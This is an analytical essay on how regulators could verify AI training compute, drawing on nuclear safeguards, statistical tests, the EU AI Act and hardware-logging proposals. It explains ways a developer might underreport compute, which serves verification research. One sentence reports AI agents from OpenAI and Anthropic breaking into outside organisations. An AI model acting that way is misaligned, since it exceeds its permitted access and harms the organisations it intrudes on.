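Chips are much more like plutonium, because they last for years, sit in known buildings and can carry serial numbers. *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, an online request for historical models of chip registration, lists fissile material among the precedents, along with firearms, cars and property. Its first criterion for a good analogy is that the tracked item is a physical object. Baker and colleagues consider high-end chips the AI input most suitable for this sort of accounting, since the chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space, whereas data and algorithms leave almost no physical trace.

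Baker sketches how such a system might borrow from nuclear practice. Countries would report the location, type and serial number of every advanced chip. Inspectors would arrive at short notice, choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. They would also count the chips in server rooms to find undeclared ones, compare the building with its floor plans to rule out hidden rooms, and monitor the few factories that make the chips.

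The IAEA's sampling formula works here without modification. Suppose a data centre reports 10,000 chips and 500 of them have gone elsewhere. For a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips, the inspector needs to check

n = 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/500)) ≈ 60

Checking chips by serial number involves hardly any measurement error, provided that nobody can forge the numbers, because each chip is either there or it isn't. This gives a reliable figure for what the site could have computed, but it does not show how much of that capacity went into a particular model.

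*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) also proposes an inventory. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. Her equivalent of the itemised list of nuclear material at a plant is a confidential hardware inventory report covering chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand the reports. She rates voluntary publication of information such as compute summaries as medium and a public database of open-source information as high, so the most feasible tools are those that do least to test a declared number.

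### How far should anyone trust the nuclear precedent?

Baker is cautiously optimistic that rules on large-scale training can be verified. Three kinds of nuclear agreement have had strong verification systems: the non-proliferation treaties, the American–Russian missile treaties and the test bans. None of the strongest systems has a known major failure. He thinks AI verification could be about as manageable if inspection methods can protect secrets at an acceptable price and governments start with a modest system they can expand. The IAEA began with research reactors and took decades to acquire its present powers.

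However, this record is weak evidence that the statistical tests work. Baker also finds that no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. The tests may have deterred diversion, but Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities instead, which the inspections of declared plants missed. The closest case to an underreported training run is North Korea, where the first inspections found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had claimed. The diplomacy that followed failed to stop the weapons programme. If AI developers behave like the governments that built secret facilities, a good test of declared training runs will push cheating towards undeclared ones.

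Covert AI training would be harder to find than covert uranium enrichment. Baker notes that making weapons-grade uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. AI would be easier to monitor in another respect, because far fewer companies make advanced chips than handle uranium.

Other writers reject the comparison more broadly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published an objection that AI lacks the hard line between peaceful and military use that nuclear technology has. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so suppliers can offer reactor fuel on condition that the country does neither. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the nuclear framework inflates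 expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, is more sympathetic to a body that would track large data centres as the IAEA tracks uranium, but doesn't think it would be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

Most of this concerns what an agreement should forbid and which institution should enforce it. A national regulator could compare two measurements of one number without a treaty or a world agency. The lack of a line between permitted and forbidden use does cause one problem, because the same chips train models and answer users' questions, often in the same building, and both jobs consist largely of the same multiplications. An inspector who measures a site's total compute still has to decide how much of it belongs to the declared run.

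Some proposals draw on organisations other than the IAEA. AMC Insights (2026) proposes modelling an AI inspectorate on the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban organisations. Unusual compute readings would trigger inspections automatically because, it argues, governments have rarely demanded inspections of a suspect with a powerful ally. Paired measurement suits such a trigger because the parties can agree on the false alarm probability before anyone is under suspicion.

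### A test for errors that multiply

An inspector estimates compute by multiplication and division, for example by multiplying the number of chips by hours, peak speed and utilisation. A 10% error in any of these factors shifts the result by 10%, whatever the size of the run. Natural logarithms suit such errors because the difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the declared figure depends only on their ratio. The difference is +0.69 if the estimate is twice the declared figure and −0.69 if it is half. In percentages, the same two estimates would be 100% above and 50% below the declared figure. A plain difference in FLOP is hard to interpret without the size of the run, since 10^24 FLOP is huge for one run and trivial for another.

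Let T be the true total, O the operator's declared value and I the inspector's estimate, corrected so that all three count the same kind of operation. For an honest operator,

O = T × e^a and I = T × e^b

where a and b are the two parties' errors on the logarithmic scale. An error of 0.1 means about 10% too high. The test statistic is

d = ln(I) − ln(O) = b − a

The size of the run drops out, as the true content of a container does in an ordinary paired difference. The order is the reverse of the nuclear one, so that underreporting makes d positive. Its variance is

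σ_d² = σ_O² + σ_I² − 2 × Cov(a, b)

If the two parties' errors are independent, their covariance is zero. If the parties share errors, the covariance is positive, which shrinks σ_d without making either figure more accurate. If the inspector divides the run into n similar parts and averages their log ratios, the variance of that average is σ_R²/n + σ_S², the same form as the variance of D.

Burr uses a similar model for nuclear measurements, with errors expressed as percentages, and warns that taking logarithms is then only an approximation. The approximation works for errors of up to about 20% in either direction, or a standard deviation of about 8%, and errors in compute estimates may well be larger. The inspector can avoid the approximation by expressing errors as factors, such as "within a factor of 1.3 either way". This still assumes that the logarithms of those factors follow a bell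 curve, which only a collection of real pairs could confirm.

The test has one side. Kimpson and colleagues observe that hidden work can only add to the energy total, so only a high reading is suspicious. At a 5% false alarm probability, the inspector raises an alarm if

d > 1.645 × σ_d

Suppose the operator's standard deviation is 0.05 and the inspector's is 0.12. If their errors are independent, σ_d is 0.13, and the alarm goes off when the inspector's estimate exceeds the declaration by more than about 24%. An operator who leaves out a fraction u of the total shifts d upwards by −ln(1 − u), which gives

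detection probability = Φ(−ln(1 − u)/σ_d − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z standard deviations. For an operator who hides 30% of the run, the probability is 86%. The same test shows how much the definitions matter. If the inspector forgot to correct for repeated work, the honest developer whose chips performed 1.5 times the declared operations would trigger the alarm 93% of the time.

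These probabilities apply to accidental errors, but an operator can also create an error deliberately. If a developer runs its chips on 20% less energy per operation than the inspector assumes, the inspector's estimate will be 20% too low. If the developer also declares 20% too little compute, d is zero on average, and the test raises an alarm only at its usual false-alarm rate, even if the inspector averages more readings.

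Kimpson and colleagues therefore don't use a bell curve. They measure the range of each quantity that the inspector can't see, set each to the value that most favours a cheat, and calculate how much work could be hidden. If the ranges are wide enough, the result can't understate the problem, but it may describe a combination that no real machine could achieve. Panda lists avoiding worst-case thinking among the lessons of nuclear verification, and a regulator that acted only on such a bound might conclude that measurement was pointless. A regulator that relied only on the log-ratio test would be trusting the operator not to tamper with the conversion factor.

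## How far apart are two honest estimates of the same training run?

No one can set an alarm threshold for the log-ratio test without knowing how far apart two honest estimates usually fall. Regulators have no inspection records to learn this from, but some developers have published enough about their models for outsiders to estimate the compute of the same training run in two ways.

### Two formulas

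The European Commission (2025) and Erben and colleagues describe the same two methods. The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × time × utilisation

Multiplying the number of chips by the time gives the GPU-hours. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. The peak rate comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the peak. Utilisation is the hardest of the four factors to estimate. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier step to finish.

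Even frequent breakdowns can have little effect on utilisation. While Meta was training Llama 3, a GPU failed about every three hours, which reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%.

The parameter-based method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and training text consists of trillions of them. For each token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. The backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, bringing the total to six. If the developer freezes some parameters, so that training leaves them unchanged, each of those needs four operations per token instead of six.

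Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their parameters among many subnetworks and use only a few of these for any one token. The formula counts only the "active" parameters, meaning those used for that token.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training budget as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the formula corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

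6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% higher. Attention can account for nearly all of the difference. This is the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it, and the short formula ignores it. It adds roughly

6 × layers × width × text length

operations per token, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Most of its training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and at that length attention adds 4% to the cost of each token. About 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, for which it adds 67%. The weighted average is about 7%.

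The short formula therefore works well for this model but wouldn't for one trained mainly on very long texts. If every text had been 131,000 tokens long, the formula would have left out 40% of the operations. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula when most of the training uses texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

Neither of these counts uses any information about the chips. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, which at their full 16-bit rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second would need 27 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 60% utilisation they would need 45 days, and at 20% they would need 136. Suppose the records showed 30 million GPU-hours, or about 76 days on the whole cluster. The hardware-based estimate would then depend on the utilisation:

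| Assumed utilisation | Hardware-based estimate (FLOP) | Compared with the detailed count |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 47% lower |
| 40% | 4.3 × 10^25 | 5% higher |
| 50% | 5.3 × 10^25 | 32% higher |
| 60% | 6.4 × 10^25 | 58% higher |

An inspector who knew the GPU-hours exactly and copied the Commission's assumption of 50% would still be about a third too high.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models. The parameter-based estimate is

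6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times as much.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's own report as saying that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. If the H800's peak rates are the same as the H100's, the chips could have performed at most 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit format in that time, and the run used 33% of that capacity.

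However, *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, reports that DeepSeek ran most of the operations in 8-bit format. The 8-bit peak is about twice as high, so the same run used only 17% of it.

| Peak rate | Capacity (FLOP) | Utilisation implied by 3.3 × 10^24 | Estimate if utilisation were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^24 | 33% | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^25 | 17% | 9.9 × 10^24 |

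Both utilisation figures describe the same work, and each is correct for its own peak rate. Combining the utilisation from one row with the peak from the other doubles or halves the estimate. The last column shows the estimate an inspector could reach by knowing only the GPU-hours and assuming 50% utilisation. With the 8-bit peak, that estimate is three times the parameter-based one and just below the EU's 10^25 threshold. At 60% utilisation, it would be above the threshold.

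The 17% is also below the usual range of 20% to 60%. Erben and colleagues take that range from a 2022 study. The study predates the spread of 8-bit training, so an inspector shouldn't apply the range to 8-bit runs without checking.

No single peak rate fits the run exactly, because DeepSeek's chips multiplied numbers in 8-bit format but added the results in 32-bit format to preserve accuracy. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak for whichever format the large multiplications use, since these make up nearly all of the work. For a chip shared by jobs in different formats, they would use the peak for the smallest format. They accept that this may overestimate the total. An overestimate suits a regulator who wants to miss nothing, but it makes some honest developers appear to have underreported.

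The two inputs also cover slightly different work. The GPU-hours are for the full training, but the 14.8 trillion tokens are only for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. DeepSeek then trained the model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. The true utilisation was therefore somewhat higher than the table shows.

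### Operations that the chips repeat

The parameter-based formula leaves out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass once, they execute eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so hardware operations are 1.33 times model operations. In the earlier example, where the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a declared 10^25, they would have had to run one and a half extra forward passes or do some other additional work.

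Utilisation has two definitions for the same reason. Developers usually quote model FLOP utilisation, which counts only model operations. Hardware utilisation, which measures how busy the chips are, also counts repeated operations. A run with a model utilisation of 40% and one full repeat of the forward pass has a hardware utilisation of 53%. If an inspector mistakes the second figure for the first, the estimate of model operations will be a third too high.

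Casper and colleagues criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for excluding repeated calculations, which the Commission's guidelines also exclude. They would count every operation the hardware carries out, even multiplications by zero. This would make inspection easier, since the declaration and the meter would cover the same operations. But repeating a calculation saves memory without making the model more capable, so two identical models could fall on opposite sides of a threshold because one developer had less memory.

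### What counts as training?

Under the EU's guidelines, one model can have two correct totals for training compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the total includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider must use the cumulative amount, which also includes compute used for activities such as generating private synthetic data.

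Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, though they note that the AI Act's preamble includes it. They argue that such data resembles any other dataset, because a developer can store it and use it to train other models. The compute is also awkward to account for, since a developer might generate 10 or 100 answers to get one good one.

The difference can be large. Suppose a tenth of the training tokens are private synthetic text from a model of the same size, and the developer keeps the best 10 of every 100 samples. Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, because it needs only forward passes. For every ten training tokens, the developer uses 60 operations per parameter on training and 20 on generating the one synthetic token and the nine it discarded. The Commission's total is therefore a third higher than the total under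 Erben and colleagues' rule.

The Commission exempts the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A developer could use this exemption by publishing its own synthetic data before training on it. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free public resources, but suggest counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before work on the model began.

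Estimates disagree more when a model is built from other models. Erben and colleagues imagine a developer combining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the largest of the ten by default, which gives 10^25 FLOP, although they recognise that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should include the compute that went into existing models whose parameters they build in, which gives 10^26 FLOP. The two totals differ by a factor of ten even if every measurement is exact.

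Other disputes barely affect the estimate. One way to train a model on human preferences uses a second, frozen copy of the model for comparison, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to count the copy's computation. Erben and colleagues calculated that all of the preference training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, a model that the research institute AllenAI built on Llama. Training the original Llama model took about 100,000 times as much.

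During reinforcement learning, reasoning models generate a great deal of text that does not appear in the pre-training token count. Erben and colleagues say that this phase accounted for a significant share of DeepSeek's total compute, and that other developers have published little about theirs. An estimate from parameter count and pre-training tokens alone would miss all of this compute, while one from GPU-hours would include it if the developer logged the hours for this phase.

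GPU-hours have the opposite weakness, because they cover everything that ran on the chips, including work that doesn't count toward the total. Erben and colleagues point out that developers would have to run exempt work on separate chips to leave it out, and therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques. But the Commission has excluded several, including the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

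### How large are the gaps in practice?

Erben and colleagues compare the two methods for 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to use both. The estimates differed on average by a factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68. They also cite the 2022 study, which found that the methods differ by a factor of two at most, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. If the 0.68 is a standard deviation, these findings are not entirely consistent, because a factor of 2.08 is only one standard deviation above the average, and a few honest pairs of estimates should differ by more than that.

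The two sets of estimates are also closely correlated, with an R² of 0.897 (1 would be a perfect fit). This does not show that the two estimates for each model are close, because AI models differ so much in size that two methods could disagree by a factor of two every time and still rank the models in nearly the same order.

A factor of 1.4 is 0.34 on the natural log scale. The log-ratio test example assumed a combined standard deviation of 0.13, which is considerably more precise than these estimates.

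Gaps of this size are well within the tenfold limit that Erben and colleagues propose, but an honest developer might still exceed that limit. The Commission's guidelines estimate the compute for eight unnamed small models. One of them, Model H, has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation. The parameter-based formula would give the same answer only if the developer had used about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as the Commission lists for any of the other models.

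Meta's Llama-3.2-1B also has 1 billion parameters, and *UberWeb* (2026) puts its training at 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If Model H is Llama-3.2-1B, the two methods differ by a factor of 12 without anyone having cheated. The true utilisation may have been far below 50%, or the GPU-hours may have included other work, such as running larger models for this one to learn from. Either way, the tenfold rule would have treated an honest developer's figures as evidence of non-compliance.

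The rule's leniency towards dishonest developers gets worse in combination with another of Erben and colleagues' recommendations, which is to base the final figure on the harmonic mean of the two estimates:

harmonic mean = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)

The harmonic mean of two estimates is always less than twice the smaller one. If a developer can lower one estimate to 5 × 10^24, the mean will be below 10^25 however large the other is. With a parameter-based estimate of 5 × 10^24 and a hardware-based estimate of 4.9 × 10^25, the gap is just under tenfold and the harmonic mean is 9.1 × 10^24. The developer would pass both tests, even though the hardware-based estimate is nearly five times the threshold.

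### The EU's 30% margin

The Commission allows its 30% margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training has finished. It expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The margin appears to be unchanged. In May 2026, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the July 2025 version, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's July update, reports no change to the margin. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold itself, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

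Two estimates can both meet the standard and still differ by a factor of 1.86. If the true total is 10^25, it is within 30% of any reported figure from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25. That gap is nearly as large as the factor of two that researchers have found between the methods.

It is still too narrow for a hardware-based estimate that assumes a textbook utilisation. A provider that assumed 40% could be wrong by half if the true figure were 20% or 60%. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, assuming 50% of the 16-bit peak gives 5.0 × 10^24, and the parameter-based figure is 34% below that. Providers that use the hardware-based method therefore need to measure their own utilisation, but the usual way of measuring it means the two estimates are no longer independent.

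### Why agreement between the two proves little

Developers normally calculate model FLOP utilisation from how quickly the model gets through its training tokens. Over a whole run, that amounts to

utilisation = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (chips × peak rate × time)

Putting this utilization figure into the hardware-based formula cancels the chips, the peak rate and the time, leaving 6 × active parameters × training tokens, which is the parameter-based estimate. The two estimates will therefore agree exactly. The 33% utilization for DeepSeek-V3 came from this kind of calculation, so multiplying it by the capacity would only give back the original 3.3 × 10^24.

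A developer could avoid the circularity by taking its utilisation from a separate measurement of the chips. The comparison would then check the developer's arithmetic, but the developer would still supply every input. Suppose the true total is 1.4 × 10^25 and the developer wants to declare 9.8 × 10^24. It can understate both the number of tokens and the GPU-hours by 30%. Both estimates then fall by 30% and agree as closely as before.

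Comparing the estimates is still useful because it catches honest mistakes. *DeepResearchEval* includes a false claim that DeepSeek-V3 took 2,788 million GPU-hours to train, which is a thousand times too many. That would imply a utilisation of about 0.03%, so anyone who did the calculation would notice the mistake. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would imply an impossible utilisation of 600% at the 16-bit peak or 300% at the 8-bit peak. A dishonest developer also has to keep more numbers consistent, including the training time and energy consumption that EU law requires providers to document.

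The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It could use this power to ask for the inputs to both formulas, as Erben and colleagues suggest, but the estimates still wouldn't be independent, because the developer would supply the inputs to both.

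The two estimates are independent only if at least one of them uses inputs from a source other than the developer's report. If the developer has published the model, the number of parameters is easy to check because anyone can count them. The number of training tokens is much harder to check, since a finished model contains no record of how much text the developer used.

Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating training compute from a model's performance. The relationship between compute and how well a model predicts text is regular enough for a regulator to make this estimate from tests it can run without the developer's records. However, a developer with better data or methods gets the same results from less compute, so the estimate would be too high. Erben and colleagues propose the method for spot checks on models that seem to be well below the threshold, where a rough estimate is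 enough.

The GPU-hours are a better prospect when the developer rents its chips, because the cloud company keeps its own record of them for billing.

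## What can hardware logs and cloud records show?

A cloud company charges by the chip-hour, so it has good reason to count them correctly, and its customers can't edit the count. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use these records to check declared runs. An inspector could apply the hardware-based formula to the rented chips, or use performance data that cloud companies already collect, such as traffic between chips. Erben and colleagues consider the traffic data more precise, but say that either method gives only an upper bound on the size of a run.

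The bound is loose because customers rent chips for everything they do, including failed experiments and answering users' questions, and they also pay for idle time. Suppose a developer rents 4 million H100-hours and declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In 8-bit format, the chips could have performed 2.8 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the declaration implies a utilisation of 32%. A true total of 1.4 × 10^25 would imply about 50%. Both rates are unremarkable, so the bill can't show whether the run was below the EU's threshold or well above it.

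Cloud bills are better evidence that a developer stayed under a compute threshold than that it crossed one. A million H100-hours could produce at most 7.1 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit format, so a developer that rented no more than that, and had no other chips, can't have crossed the 10^25 threshold. But one cloud company's bills may not cover all the chips a developer used, because, as Erben and colleagues point out, it could split its work among several companies.

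Cloud records are also much weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company are closely tied or are the same company. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so their usage records provide no independent check on the declaration. The problem is milder when the companies are separate but share a financial interest, as with Amazon and Microsoft, which have invested billions in developers that rent their chips.

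### Counters and job schedulers

To convert chip-hours into operations, an inspector needs to know the chips' utilisation. AI chips have counters that record their activity, but the utilisation figure in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool is only the share of time in which the chip was running at least one program, so a chip doing light work all day can show 100% utilisation. Lower-level counters can count arithmetic operations directly.

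However, if several programs run on a chip at once, a chip-wide counter doesn't show how much of the work belonged to each, because it counts instructions from all of them together. If a chip shows 60% utilisation while a declared training run shares it with another job, the run might account for 50 of those percentage points or for 20. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, add that the software for dividing chips among customers hides low-level readings, which makes attribution even harder. Large training runs normally have their chips to themselves, so this would rarely be a problem for an honest developer. But the operator decides what else runs on a chip, so a dishonest one could run other jobs alongside training to obscure how much compute it used.

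A job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, records which chips each job used and for how long. If jobs don't share chips, an inspector can use this log to add up one run's chip-hours and leave out exempt work, which isn't possible with a cloud bill. However, the log measures time rather than operations, and the operator runs the scheduler and labels the jobs.

Monfared and colleagues also warn that the operator can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. They tested a way to measure activity without trusting either the chip or the computer that controls it. An outside party sends the chip a fresh puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication, and times the answer. A chip that is busy with something else takes longer, so the test can reveal that a supposedly idle chip is working. It doesn't count the operations in a training run, and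 Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use, not proofs.

### What can EU regulators demand?

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a model's provider, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and obtain access to it. Both powers took effect in August, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

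The Commission could use these powers to collect the inputs for several estimates of the same run, but the provider would still supply all of them. According to Erben and colleagues, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware to check the figures directly.

Records are harder to get from cloud companies. Information requests go to companies that develop models or put them on the market, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and a company that only rents out chips does neither. About three-quarters of data centres are also outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore expect that compulsory access to cloud records would require either enforcing EU law abroad or an arrangement with countries such as the United States. They suggest a voluntary scheme instead, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records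 as proof of compliance. Developers that had underreported their compute would not ask, though an honest one just under the threshold might well do so.

So far, the Commission seems to have used its powers for things other than checking training compute, which none of the accounts cited here mentions. TIC's en la Web reports that the first requests went to more than 30 providers and dealt with safety, copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Those requests followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, was still reporting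 questions about safety incidents in late November.

### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a record that the chips themselves would create. It would work like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly freezes it and copies the part of the model in its memory. The operator stores this snapshot, and the chip logs a hash of it. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from the data, but that practically no other data would produce.
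2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, consisting of the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved along the way. It gives the inspector hashes of all this.
3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of who owns which chips, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the logged hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching snapshot and the transcript of the run that led to it.
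5. The inspector re-runs parts of the transcript to test whether it is genuine, and then works out the run's total compute from it.

The snapshots have to come at random because an operator that knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model beforehand.

How many chips does the inspector need to check? If the run lasts 30 days and the inspector checks once in that time, Shavit's formula for the number of chips, s, reduces to

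s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × r)

where p is the desired chance of finding at least one chip with evidence of the run, q is the share of the operator's chips that the run must have used, and r is the chance that such a chip took at least one snapshot. In one of Shavit's examples, the run takes 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at a full 10^15 operations per second, it would need about 3,800 chips for 30 days. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, q is 3.8%. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, r is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. For a 90% chance of success, the inspector needs

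s = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.038 × 0.95) ≈ 63 chips

Shavit gives these totals for a full year of monthly checks:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Checks per year if the operator has 100,000 chips | Checks per year if it has 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The stated chance of detection applies only to runs of at least twice the listed size, because a snapshot from before a run crossed the threshold does not prove that it went on to cross it. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP, the inspector has to plan for one of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and check about twice as many chips.

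The inspector uses sampling, like the item tests at a nuclear plant, to look for one clear contradiction, such as a snapshot that no declared run explains. Sampling doesn't measure the compute. The inspector calculates that from the transcript in the last step, so the result can be no more reliable than the test of whether the transcript is genuine.

Shavit's proposal also has a gap in coverage, because AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and their built-in software has no simple way of telling whether it should be taking snapshots. Until someone solves this, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not apply to them.

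### Running the work again

Re-execution is the closest computing comes to taking a second measurement. The original operations are gone, but an inspector can repeat part of the training from saved checkpoints. The inspector loads one checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The match is only approximate because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the rounding differences build up. Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original training, so the inspector checks only a sample of checkpoint pairs.

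This measurement of compute is far more precise than any a radiation detector can make. An inspector who has the code can count the operations in a segment almost exactly. Steps of the same kind use nearly the same amount of compute, so the inspector can estimate the total for all the segments from a few of them. For the D statistic, σ_D would be close to zero. But the developer supplies the list of segments, and the real run may have had more.

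Baker and colleagues divide the problem into two requirements. The declared work must produce the declared results, and it must be impractical to create such a record without doing that work. Sampling works well for checking the first requirement. If a developer has faked 100 of a run's 1,000 segments, an inspector who re-runs 29 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

The second requirement is much harder to meet. A developer could cut the middle out of a long run and present the two ends as one shorter run. Every segment would be genuine except the one at the join, and an inspector who re-runs 29 of 1,000 segments has only a 2.9% chance of picking it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as checking that the model's parameters never change abruptly. A developer could also leave out the beginning by presenting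 a partly trained model as the starting point. Shavit would prevent this by making developers generate the starting parameters with a known random-number formula, which the inspector can repeat.

The training code can itself be fraudulent. Baker and colleagues describe a program that appears to train a model but actually overwrites it with finished values hidden in its data. They list more than a dozen constraints that might rule out such tricks, including a random order for the training data, but say it is unclear which ones would be enough. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. A random order isn't possible when the model generates its own data during training, as often happens in reinforcement learning.

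Even a perfect re-execution would miss work that left no trace in the model, such as generating synthetic samples that the developer then discarded. The EU's cumulative total includes that work.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya notes that a mismatch could be due to cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. If cheats can blame a malfunction, the check deters much less, and if inspectors treat every fault as fraud, the agreement collapses. Cankaya wants thorough testing to find the typical causes of false alarms, and an agreed procedure for investigating them. Without such testing, nobody can state a false alarm probability for re-execution, however precise its operation counts are.

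### Counts signed by the hardware

A different approach is to count operations as they happen, on equipment the operator can't alter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that places each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, which monitors the data going in and out and signs statements about it. A regulator could receive a signed statement that training a model took less than 10^25 FLOP without learning the exact figure or anything else about the model.

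The hard part is adding up the counts from thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests attaching a log to all data that leaves a chip, with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data. The receiving chip adds new entries to its own log, and where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

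Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's work, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which adds up to the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million sources would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that AI chips normally exchange.

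A developer could try to reset the count by removing a half-trained model from the system and bringing it back as ordinary data, which Petrie and Aarne call "laundering". They would require either an auditor to vouch for incoming data or a waiting period before the developer could use it. If the system stopped every run at 10^26 FLOP and imposed a three-month delay on outside data, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP this way.

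A signature shows where a count came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the count is accurate. Petrie and Aarne would take each chip's count from its performance counters, the code it runs or its power use, so any error in those would carry into the total. The total also includes any unrelated work the chip has done since its last restart, and may miss work on synthetic data that the developer threw away.

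None of this is close to routine use. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with the feature built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in the most advanced training, counting from when a manufacturer started work on the feature. They think the network card, which connects a chip to the rest of the cluster, is the most promising part for outsiders to modify sooner.

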